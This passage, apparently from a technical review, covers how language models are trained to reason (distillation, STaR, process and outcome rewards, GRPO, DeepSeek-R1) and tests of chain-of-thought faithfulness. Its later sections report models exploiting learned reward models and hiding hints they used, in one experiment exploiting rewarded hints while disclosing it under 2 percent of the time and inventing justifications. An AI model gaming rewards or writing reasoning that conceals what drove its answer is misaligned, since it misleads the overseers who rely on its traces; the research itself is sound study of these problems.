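| Hsieh and colleagues | PaLM, 540 billion | T5, 220 million | 800 questions | SVAMP | 62.6 | 65.5 |

(In the first six rows, the researchers removed solutions with wrong answers before training on steps. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require factual knowledge, QuaRel has questions about physical relationships such as friction, and ANLI tests whether one text follows from another. SVAMP is a set of arithmetic word problems.)

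Written steps usually helped with arithmetic, but results on commonsense questions conflicted. Ho and colleagues' largest student model did better on 5 of 12 tasks, including both commonsense sets, when trained on answers alone than when trained on written steps. They found that its reasoning was often logical even when its CommonsenseQA answer was marked wrong, because the choice between options was subjective. Training on answers may teach a model which options the dataset's makers tended to prefer.

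These results also suggest that STaR's gain on CommonsenseQA may have been measured against a weak baseline. STaR reached 72.5 percent, compared with 60.0 percent for GPT-J trained on answers alone. Ho and colleagues' student, which is about the size of GPT-J, reached 76.2 percent when trained on answers alone, though the comparison is loose because the models and training settings differ.

Magister and colleagues included the correct answer in the prompt for the teacher, PaLM, much like a hint in STaR. This raised the share of usable solutions on the GSM8K training problems from 60 to 79 percent. In the solutions they compared with and without the answer, most of the improvement came from the teacher repairing a wrong or missing step. The student scored 22.0 percent after training on PaLM's solutions and 19.9 percent after training on the dataset's human-written ones. Many of its remaining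 mistakes were in arithmetic, and a program that recalculated every equation raised the 22.0 percent score to 38.2.

Fine-tuning on PaLM's solutions lowered the StrategyQA score slightly, by about two test questions. Fine-tuning on human-written steps raised it to 72.0 percent. Magister and colleagues suggest that small models lack the facts needed to answer these questions.

### How many solutions, and how clean?

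A student model learns more from several solutions to each question than from one. Training on 64 solutions per question raised the score of Ho and colleagues' student on MultiArith from 33.3 to 53.3 percent. Li and colleagues tested their student on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. It scored 50.0 percent after training on one solution per question, below the 60.2 percent it reached after training on answers alone. Thirty solutions per question raised its score to 67.0 percent, and fifty gave no further gain.

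Both groups sampled at temperatures at least as high as those that had harmed STaR. Their results probably differed because a teacher with 175 billion parameters is less likely than GPT-J to reach a right answer by luck.

Ho and colleagues read their teacher model's 170 correct-answer solutions to a set of questions about dates and found faulty or misleading reasoning in 47 of them, so some of the correct answers were partly luck. A student model trained on all 170 scored 60.4 percent, one trained on the 123 sound solutions scored 55.0 percent, and one trained on a random 123 of the 170 scored 50.5 percent. Sound solutions were therefore better training data than the same number of mixed ones, but discarding the faulty solutions still lowered the score. The test had 111 questions, so each of these two differences amounts to five or six answers. Later studies examined more thoroughly whether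 wrong traces can be useful training data.

Ho and colleagues also noticed that many datasets reuse the same question templates with different names and numbers. When they kept any template from appearing in both the training and test data, the student's score on MultiArith fell from 34.4 to 21.4 percent. Some of what the student had learned carried over to new templates, but part of its apparent reasoning skill was familiarity with the form of the questions.

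A student model can also imitate its teacher's writing without matching its reasoning ability. Crowd workers compared solutions from Li and colleagues' student with those from a model over 100 times larger and showed no clear preference, although the larger model usually gave more correct answers. Li and colleagues saw many promising chains of thought go wrong in the last few tokens, and warned that a student's answer is not guaranteed to result from the process it describes.

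### Learning from steps without writing them

Hsieh and colleagues wanted a small model that would benefit from rationales without spending time writing them. One of their examples is a room 11 feet long and 15 feet wide, for which the owner already has 16 square feet of carpet. PaLM's rationale states that area is length times width, and its answer is (11 × 15) − 16. The student trains on the rationale and the answer as two separate outputs for the same question. A tag in front of the question tells it which one to produce, and the loss is

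L = L_label + λ L_rationale

Each term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss for that output, and λ sets the weight of the rationale term. After training, the student receives only the tag for the answer, so it writes no rationale. It can still benefit from learning to write rationales, because that training changed parameters it also uses for answering.

The student did better when it produced the rationale and the answer as separate outputs than when it wrote the rationale and then the answer in one text. On ANLI, the single text gave 43.5 percent, no better than training on answers alone, and the separate outputs gave 49.6 percent. The method also needed less data. On e-SNLI, another set of inference questions, a student trained this way on an eighth of the examples beat one trained on the full set with answers alone. A T5 with 770 million parameters, trained on 80 percent of ANLI, outperformed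 PaLM prompted with worked examples.

The gains on the other three datasets were smaller, between 1.1 and 2.9 points for the smallest student. Nye and colleagues had found no benefit when they trained scratchpad models to answer addition problems directly. Long addition needs many dependent steps, which may not fit into a single run. Hsieh and colleagues' tasks depend more on recognising relevant facts and relationships, which training on rationales may help with.

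In this design, the student model writes its answer and any rationale the user requests in separate runs, so the rationale cannot have contributed to the answer. The rationale may still describe a valid reason, but a reader has no basis for treating it as a record of how the model reached its answer.

### Specialised skill and general ability

All these student models were trained for particular tasks, which can damage their other abilities. In *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning* (2023), Fu and colleagues trained T5 models with up to 11 billion parameters on GPT-3.5's solutions to mathematics problems. The models became better at multi-step arithmetic but worse at the varied tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a general test of reasoning. Fu and colleagues attribute this to small models' limited capacity, which specialising concentrates on one skill, leaving less for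 others.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's reasoning. Huang and Chang cite work by Chung and colleagues, who fine-tuned PaLM and T5 on about 1,800 tasks and found that the models kept their ability to reason only if the mixture included chains of thought. Both results suggest that a model tends to lose skills that its fine-tuning data leave out. Developers can reduce the loss by mixing data. *Magistral* (2025) reports that when Mistral trained a 24-billion-parameter model on a larger model's reasoning traces, it made 10 percent of the examples general instructions to preserve other abilities.

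A model trained on written steps for a few tasks can sometimes perform a different one. In what they call a preliminary experiment, Li and colleagues trained a student model on written steps for ANLI, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, then prompted it to judge the sentiment of film reviews, a task it had not trained on. It was right 79.6 percent of the time, while a comparison model trained without written steps gave answers outside the permitted options.

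### Do imitators learn to reason?

By 2023, many developers were fine-tuning open models on ChatGPT's responses to build cheap general assistants. In May of that year, Gudibande and colleagues argued in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that such models mostly copy ChatGPT's style. They trained models with up to 13 billion parameters, and crowd workers rated the models' responses about as good as ChatGPT's. But on benchmarks, the models closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the imitation data covered well. They reproduced ChatGPT's confident style but not its factual accuracy. The researchers concluded that open developers should focus on building better base models.

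A month later, Mukherjee and colleagues were more optimistic in *Orca*. They argued that earlier imitators had learned from too few examples, and from answers that left out the teacher's reasoning. They instructed ChatGPT and GPT-4 to explain their reasoning, then trained a 13-billion-parameter model, Orca, on about 5 million ChatGPT responses and 1 million GPT-4 responses. Orca scored more than twice as high on BIG-Bench Hard as Vicuna, an earlier imitator of the same size, and roughly matched ChatGPT, but remained behind GPT-4.

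Orca also had far more training data than Vicuna, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of explanations. Its questions came from FLAN, a collection of academic tasks that resemble benchmark questions more closely than ordinary chats do. Gudibande and colleagues had found that imitation works on tasks the data cover well, which could explain part of Orca's success.

Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) later tested the effect of the explanations more directly in *Compress-Distill*. They collected about 283,000 correct traces from a large Qwen model and trained students on either the traces or only the final answers. The table shows overall accuracy, in percent, on a mixture of mathematics, science, medical and general questions. These students were trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters.

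| Student | Final answers only | Full traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion | 39.0 | 52.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 59.0 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 78.1 | 86.2 |

When Griot and colleagues updated all the parameters instead, the gaps were much larger, partly for the trivial reason that both Qwen student models trained on answers alone kept writing until they reached the length limit on nearly every question.

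In *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning traces with complete final responses. The traces of their teacher model, GPT-5.6-Luna, are hidden, so they trained another model to reconstruct plausible ones. Adding the reconstructed traces to the training data raised a 1.5-billion-parameter student's accuracy by 8.9 points on GSM8K and 6.4 points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Each figure comes from a single run. The gain suggests that worked steps can help a student even if they are not the ones the teacher took.

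These experiments, and the strong small models that DeepSeek distilled from its reasoning model R1 in 2025, support Mukherjee and colleagues' view that detailed reasoning teaches more than finished answers. They do not refute Gudibande and colleagues on factual knowledge, because a student model cannot learn facts from traces that do not contain them. The base model also still matters. Recent students may already have been pretrained on a great deal of step-by-step reasoning, and fine-tuning may mainly teach them to use it. Zelikman and colleagues found that STaR required some initial ability, and with the older and smaller GPT-2 the loop failed to get started even on addition.

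## 2022 to early 2025: reasoning is trained by reward

STaR keeps any solution that ends in the right answer, even if its reasoning is bad. People or a trained model can make the reward stricter by also grading the steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared grading the steps with grading only the final answer, on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind.

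They measured final-answer error, the share of problems the model gets wrong, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems whose written solution contains at least one wrong step. Human raters estimated trace error from 200 correct solutions per method. The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them.

| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Final-answer error (%) | Trace error (%) |
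|---|---|---|---|
| STaR-style filtering by final answer | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Fine-tuning on human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| STaR-style filtering by final answer | Outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Fine-tuning on human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Fine-tuning on human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward model, no human solutions | Outcome reward model | 13.8 | 5.5 |
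| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning with an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7 | 3.4 |

The models in the first two rows had almost the same final-answer error, but the one trained only on final answers made faulty steps nearly twice as often. In one problem, a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings, and the model must work out how many he uses every 2 days. It correctly found 6 masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by 2 to get 12, the right answer.

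The trace error rates are rough. The first two were 7.9 and 4.8 percent when a solution counted as faulty only if both raters found a mistake, but 31.7 and 18.0 percent when one rater was enough.

### Reward models that grade steps

An outcome reward model learns to predict, after each step, whether the solution will end in the right answer. A program can produce the training labels by checking final answers. A process reward model learns to predict whether all the steps so far are correct. To get labels for this, Uesato and colleagues paid people to mark the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions.

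The outcome reward model did almost as well as the process reward model. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels more often (85 percent) than with the answer labels it was trained on (77 percent). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

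Uesato and colleagues also gave a safety argument for process feedback, which they did not test. A model rewarded for users' reported satisfaction could learn to shift users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people judge each action separately, the model gets no reward later for having caused such a shift, so training does not encourage it. But graders see only the written steps, which Uesato and colleagues note may not represent the model's internal reasoning. A process reward can therefore make the steps more correct without making them more faithful to that reasoning.

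Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected far more human labels for MATH, a harder set of competition problems. People graded about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions written by a model based on GPT-4. A process reward model trained on these labels picked a correct solution for 78.2 percent of 500 test problems, choosing from 1,860 solutions to each. An outcome reward model reached 72.4 percent and a majority vote 69.6 percent.

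The two reward models had trained on different solutions, which made them hard to compare directly. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment with matched data, using their best process reward model in place of the human graders, and process labels still gave better results. They used reward models only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the solver.

### Labelling steps automatically

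Human grading is expensive, especially for difficult mathematics. Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced it with a sampling procedure. They take a solution up to a given step and have another model, the completer, finish it several times. They then label the step by how many of the N completions end in the correct answer a*:

hard label = 1 if any aⱼ = a*, otherwise 0

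soft label = (1/N) Σⱼ 1(aⱼ = a*)

A solution to the tennis-ball problem might begin "5 + 2 = 7", counting cans as balls. If one of eight completions corrects the mistake and reaches 11, the step's soft label is 0.125 and its hard label is 1. Under hard labels, a wrong step therefore gets full credit if the completer can repair it even once in the sample. A correct step can also get a 0 if the completer is too weak to finish the problem.

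The researchers labelled about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems in this way, using a 7-billion-parameter model to generate eight completions per step. They trained their reward model on hard labels, which worked with an ordinary language-model training program. They then used the reward model to train Mistral-7B by reinforcement learning, with a reward after every step.

| Training of Mistral-7B | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
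|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on solutions | 77.9 | 28.6 |
| Further fine-tuning on its own correct solutions | 79.0 | 29.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, outcome reward model | 81.8 | 31.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, Math-Shepherd's process reward model | 84.1 | 33.0 |

Step rewards improved on an outcome reward model by about two points. But the step labels come entirely from final answers, so they measure how useful a step is to a particular completer rather than whether it is logically correct, which is what Uesato and colleagues' raters judged.

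### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes o1's ability to a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" that teaches the model to use its chain of thought productively. OpenAI reported that o1 placed among the top 500 US students on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the national mathematics olympiad, and reached the 89th percentile in competitive programming.

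OpenAI published graphs in which o1's accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think on each question. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, programmer Simon Willison described the new models as a specialised extension of "think step by step" prompting.

OpenAI's announcement of o1 left out the algorithm, the training problems and how the company calculated the reward, and OpenAI hid the raw traces from users. Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had graded steps, answers or both during training. Many tried process reward models and tree search, in which a program explores alternative next steps.

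DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published the first detailed account of a comparable model in January 2025 and a revised version in *Nature* that September. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, and R1 by a longer process meant to make its traces readable and the model more useful in general.

### How GRPO assigns credit

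Both models learned through group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question q, the current model π_old writes a group of G attempts o₁ to o_G, which receive rewards r₁ to r_G. Training then adjusts the parameters θ to increase

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ ( min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) ) ]

where

ρᵢ = π_θ(oᵢ | q) / π_old(oᵢ | q)

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

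The ratio ρᵢ measures how much more probable an attempt has become since the model wrote it. The advantage Aᵢ measures how many standard deviations the attempt scored above its group's average. Clipping limits how much one batch of attempts can change the model. With ε = 0.2, for example, the objective stops rewarding increases in a correct attempt's probability once it is 20 percent more probable than before. The last term penalises divergence from a reference model π_ref, with a weight of β.

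Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are right. The rewards are 1, 1 and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The advantages are

right attempt: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73

wrong attempt: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

If seven of the eight attempts were right, each right attempt would get an advantage of only +0.38, and the wrong one would get −2.65. If all eight were right or all eight wrong, every advantage would be 0, so the model learns only from problems that it sometimes solves.

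An attempt's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. At the start of an update, when ρᵢ = 1, and leaving out the penalty, the gradient is

∇J = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ Aᵢ Σₜ ∇log π_θ(oᵢ,ₜ | q, oᵢ,₁, …, oᵢ,ₜ₋₁) ]

The factor Aᵢ does not depend on t, so every token in an attempt receives the same credit. If an attempt reaches 11 by luck through "5 × 2 + 1 = 11", each token of that faulty line gets +1.73. If another attempt correctly writes "2 cans of 3 balls make 6 balls" and then makes a mistake in the addition, each token of that correct sentence gets −0.58.

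Over many attempts, these errors partly cancel out. A step that helps appears more often in correct attempts than in incorrect ones, so its probability tends to rise. Text that doesn't affect the answer gets roughly equal amounts of positive and negative credit. GRPO can therefore strengthen reasoning that the model needs, but the accuracy reward does not require the words to mean what a reader would think they mean.

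Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older algorithm that the Math-Shepherd team used, can give different tokens different credit. It trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict the final reward from the text so far. According to the supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), such predictions are especially hard for long traces because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. In a test on MATH, a carefully tuned PPO performed almost as well as GRPO but needed more memory and computation.

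### R1-Zero's rise on AIME

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek did not fine-tune it on any worked solutions first. In a short template, DeepSeek instructed the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own markers. The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and to using this format. To measure accuracy, a program compared mathematical answers with known solutions and ran code against test cases.

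At each training step, R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. After 10,400 steps, its average score on AIME 2024 had risen from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and a majority vote over several attempts raised it to 86.7 percent. The January 2025 preprint of *DeepSeek-R1* gives the same score for the vote but 71.0 percent for a single attempt, and it lists 74.4 percent for the September 2024 version of o1. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the difference between 71.0 and 77.9 percent is about two problems.

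R1-Zero's traces grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens during training, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common, although longer responses may account for some of the increase. In one trace, an intermediate version of the model stopped partway through its algebra, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," and started again from the original equation.

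Responses grew longer partly because Guo and colleagues raised the length limit, though they present the growth as something the model developed by itself. The limit was 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and 65,536 afterwards. Response length and accuracy both jumped when the limit changed, and the use of "wait" rose sharply at around the same time.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that DeepSeek-V3-Base already produced some self-reflection of this kind before reinforcement learning. It also found that common versions of GRPO favour long wrong answers, because they divide each attempt's update by its length. A long wrong attempt therefore gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one. This means longer traces are not always a sign of more useful reasoning.

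### Making the traces readable

R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese within a single trace. DeepSeek had trained its base model mostly on these two languages, and the accuracy reward did not penalize switching between them. The penalty for diverging from the reference model did little to prevent gradual change, because it had a weight of 0.001 and DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps.

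For R1, the developers added a language-consistency reward:

R_language = number of words in the target language / total number of words

DeepSeek calculated the language consistency reward on the chain of thought and added it to the other rewards, so a trace with 90 percent of its words in the right language earned 0.9. It tested the reward by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Language mixing gradually got worse without the reward, while consistency stayed stable with it. Mathematics scores were about the same with the reward, and coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted this loss to make the traces easier to read.

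R1's training had four stages:

1. Fine-tune DeepSeek-V3-Base on thousands of readable traces.
2. Apply reinforcement learning with rewards for accuracy, format and consistent language.
3. Use the resulting model to write about 600,000 correct and readable reasoning examples, add about 200,000 others for tasks such as writing and translation, and fine-tune the base model again on both.
4. Apply reinforcement learning again, adding rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness near the end.

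The traces for the first stage were adapted from R1-Zero's. People rewrote some in a conversational style, another language model imitated these rewrites, and people checked the results. R1-Zero had tended to write "we" or to avoid pronouns, while R1 more often wrote "I". Guo and colleagues warn that this style may lead users to trust the model too much, and that the vivid reasoning patterns mostly reflect choices made by DeepSeek's engineers. R1's conversational style is therefore poor evidence that its traces are faithful.

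The table shows scores in percent after each stage. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, LiveCodeBench has programming problems, and AlpacaEval compares responses to general requests.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 75.8 | 50.0 | 24.7 |
| R1 after stage 1 | 59.0 | 66.1 | 57.5 | 50.1 |
| R1 after stage 2 | 74.0 | 70.7 | 63.5 | 55.8 |
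| R1 after stage 3 | 78.1 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 62.1 |
| R1 after stage 4 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 87.6 |

R1 was far better than R1-Zero at general requests and programming, slightly better on AIME, and worse on GPQA Diamond. It also scored lower on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, with 78.8 percent against R1-Zero's 88.1. On ARC Prize's test of abstract visual puzzles, R1-Zero scored 14 percent and R1 scored 15. The human-style traces evidently made R1 easier to use, but most of its skill at problems with checkable answers did not depend on them.

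The last stage also used learned reward models. One scored the harmlessness of the whole response, including the reasoning. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning. DeepSeek limited training with these models to the final 400 steps because R1 could learn to exploit them. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.

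### Why DeepSeek dropped process rewards

Guo and colleagues tried process rewards early in the project and abandoned them for three reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. It is also hard to judge whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too slow to collect at scale. Finally, a model under training will find ways to exploit a learned reward model, which developers then have to retrain. Guo and colleagues still considered process reward models good at ranking finished answers, as Lightman and colleagues had found. They published no scores from their attempts and said that their failure did not prove the method unworkable.

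Long traces are also harder to label step by step. Uesato and colleagues labelled every step after the first major mistake as incorrect. If R1-Zero tried a wrong approach, noticed and recovered, this rule would label even the recovery as incorrect, although the trace succeeds because of it. Math-Shepherd's labels handle this better, because the model that completes the solution from each step can also recover, but they require many extra samples per step.

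Later work mostly accepts that learned step graders can be exploited and looks for ways around the problem. *VeriGate* (2026) calls it problematic to rely naively on them as the main reward. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a process reward model brings back the weakness that checking answers by program had removed, and proposes checking individual steps by program too. Other papers keep the graders but change how they work. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses a grader that writes out its reasons before judging a step. It is designed for tasks in which a model also looks up documents, where a step can be logically valid but unsupported by the evidence.

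### New ability, or better use of old ability?

R1-Zero's accuracy rose fivefold on AIME, but this leaves open whether it learned to solve new kinds of problem or became more reliable at problems its base model could sometimes solve. Researchers study this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

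Training can make a model much more useful while reducing the number of problems it can solve. On a hypothetical test with two problems, a base model solves the first in 5 percent of attempts and the second in 2 percent, for an average of 3.5 percent. With 64 attempts at each problem, its chances of solving them at least once are 96 and 73 percent, for an average pass@64 of about 84 percent. Training then raises the first problem's success rate to 80 percent and lowers the second's to 0. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises to 40 percent, but average pass@64 falls to 50 percent because the model no longer solves the second problem.

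Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models trained by RLVR with their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and often overtook them. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The base models also already gave a fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

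A model given hundreds of attempts may reach some correct answers by luck. Yue and colleagues read solutions to the hardest problems the base models had solved and found valid reasoning for most of them, so guessing does not explain the whole result. But their experiments used fairly small models and limited training, so they do not show what longer training could do.

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) took up that point in *ProRL*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles as well as mathematics and code. To keep the model exploring, they penalized divergence from a reference model, which they periodically reset. On some puzzles, the original model failed every sampled attempt, while the trained one succeeded. The gains were largest where the original model was weakest. On some mathematics tasks it already handled well,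 pass@128 did not improve or even fell, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. The starting model had been distilled from R1, so the experiment tests what reinforcement learning adds to a model that can already write long traces.

The sceptics' most striking evidence came from *Spurious Rewards* (2025), which measured how much Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500 after training with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness.

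| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Deliberately wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Correct format only | 13.8 |

A random reward contains no information about mathematics, but GRPO's clipping can still push a model further towards what it already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it, and its answers were more accurate when they contained code. During training with spurious rewards, the share of answers containing code rose from about 65 to over 90 percent. The same rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, which did not tend to reason this way.

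The model may also have memorized test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60 percent of a MATH-500 question, it could complete the rest word for word about 55 percent of the time. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which could not have been in its training data, only accurate rewards gave steady improvement. The gains from random rewards therefore reflect this model and this test more than RLVR in general, but they do show that a higher score after training is not enough to prove a new ability.

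*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris et al., 2026) also supports the view that much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from skills the model already has. It used reinforcement learning to bring a Qwen2.5 model to 91 percent on GSM8K by adjusting only 13 parameters. So few parameters can hardly store new mathematical knowledge, but they could switch the model into a way of working it had learned in pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates at least 100 times as large to reach the same accuracy. GSM8K is easy for current models, though, so this result does not show that harder problems require as little change.

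DeepSeek's own evidence is mixed. In the *Nature* supplement, it acknowledges that the base model had seen a great deal of reasoning in pretraining, including web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models. Early attempts at reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters failed, as responses grew longer and more repetitive without becoming more accurate on AIME. But the developers later applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before o1 and so is unlikely to have learned from reasoning traces like o1's. It scored 22.3 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 percent for the ordinary fine-tuned version. One of the failed models also had 7 billion parameters, so size cannot be the only factor. Qwen2-Math's extra training on mathematics is a likely reason for its success.

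Small artificial settings allow a cleaner test because researchers control everything the model has seen. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) taught a model a set of invented functions with meaningless names, then rewarded it for correctly combining two of them. The model gained a new ability to chain functions it already knew, and could combine more than two, which it had not done in training. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions, much as in STaR, did not have this effect.

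*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tested when this happens, using synthetic problems built from known operations. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only if pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were just beyond what the model could reliably do. This helps reconcile the conflicting results. RLVR mostly makes a model more reliable on familiar mathematics, but it can teach the model to combine skills in new ways on suitably difficult problems. The model must already succeed occasionally, because GRPO gets no signal from a group of attempts that all fail.

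The same experiments also rewarded models for correct intermediate steps, which a program could check because the problems were synthetic. These process rewards reduced the number of right answers reached through invalid reasoning, the weakness Uesato and colleagues had found in training on final answers alone.

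## 2023 to 2025: tests of whether the steps explain the answer

Nobody can yet read a large model's internal computation well enough to compare it with the chain of thought, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. In a mention test, they add a hint to the question, find the cases where it changes the answer, and check whether the model mentions the hint in its chain of thought. In an intervention test, they change the chain of thought, for example by cutting it short, and check whether the answer changes.

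A mention test can show that the written steps leave out a known influence on the answer, such as a hint. An intervention test can show that the answer depends on the steps. A model can pass one test and fail the other, since it may rely heavily on its steps without mentioning the hint, or mention the hint in steps that had no effect on its answer.

### Hints that models leave out

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the mention test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They arranged the options in a prompt's multiple-choice examples so that the correct one always had the same letter. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter even when it was wrong, and justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent on a suite of tasks.

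*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) applied similar tests to reasoning models. One question was which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. The model normally gives the correct answer, Mississippian. Chua and Evans added to the question that a Stanford professor favoured another option, Hohokam, and kept the cases in which the model switched to it. A second model then judged whether the written reasoning attributed the switch to the professor. Merely repeating the professor's opinion did not count.

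One response passed because the model wrote that it should respect the professor's choice even though Mississippian seemed the best fit. Another failed because the model only asserted that the Hohokam were associated with the mounds. The table shows the percentage of switched answers for which models described the hint's influence.

| Hint | Qwen QwQ-32B | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best non-reasoning model |
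|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 47 | 68 | 59 | 13 |
| Black square next to an option, as in earlier examples | 17 | 35 | 25 | 3 |
| Long argument for an option | 16 | 47 | 34 | 2 |
| Answer inserted as if the model had already given it | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Chua and Evans suspect that the difference comes from training. Developers of ordinary chat models often use a reward model that scores the whole response, including the written steps, and it may score a confident explanation higher than an admission of deference to the hint. R1's main reward depended on the answer, so it put no such pressure on the steps. When Chua and Evans prompted GPT-4o to act as a reward model, it favoured responses that left out the hint. This evidence is indirect, since they had no access to the reward models that developers used.

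### Anthropic's test of reasoning models

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic got a less encouraging result in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They tested models with six kinds of hint on questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and GPQA, a set of harder science questions. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints in 25 percent of the cases where it used them, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 percent.

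R1's score is lower than its 59 percent in Chua and Evans's professor test partly because this score averages over several kinds of hint, some of which models rarely mention. One of Anthropic's prompts stated that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, and then gave an answer. VentureBeat's *Don't believe reasoning models' chains of thought, says Anthropic* reports that Claude mentioned this hint 41 percent of the time and R1 19 percent.

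Claude's explanations averaged 2,064 tokens when they omitted the hint and 1,439 when they mentioned it. The Decoder takes this as a sign that models work hard to build misleading justifications, but the difference in length is weak evidence of concealment because models also mentioned hints less often on harder questions, which tend to need longer traces.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether further outcome-based reinforcement learning would make the model acknowledge hints more often. It did at first, but the mention rate levelled off at 28 percent on MMLU and 20 percent on GPQA. Outcome-based training gives the model no extra reward for acknowledging a hint if it can use the hint just as well without doing so.

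In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to exploit the hints but disclosed this in fewer than 2 percent of cases, so someone reading the traces would usually have missed it. They often invented reasons why the wrong answer was right.

*Reasoning for No Reason*, an article on the study, objects that these hints were simpler than many real situations, because the model could repeat the suggested answer without reasoning. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave six types of hint to 12 open-weight reasoning models and found that overall mention rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

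### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the text

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, intervened on the text instead. They had a 175-billion-parameter chat model write 100 chains of thought for each question in eight multiple-choice tasks, and then changed the chains in four ways:

- **Cutting.** They stopped the text after each sentence and asked for the answer.
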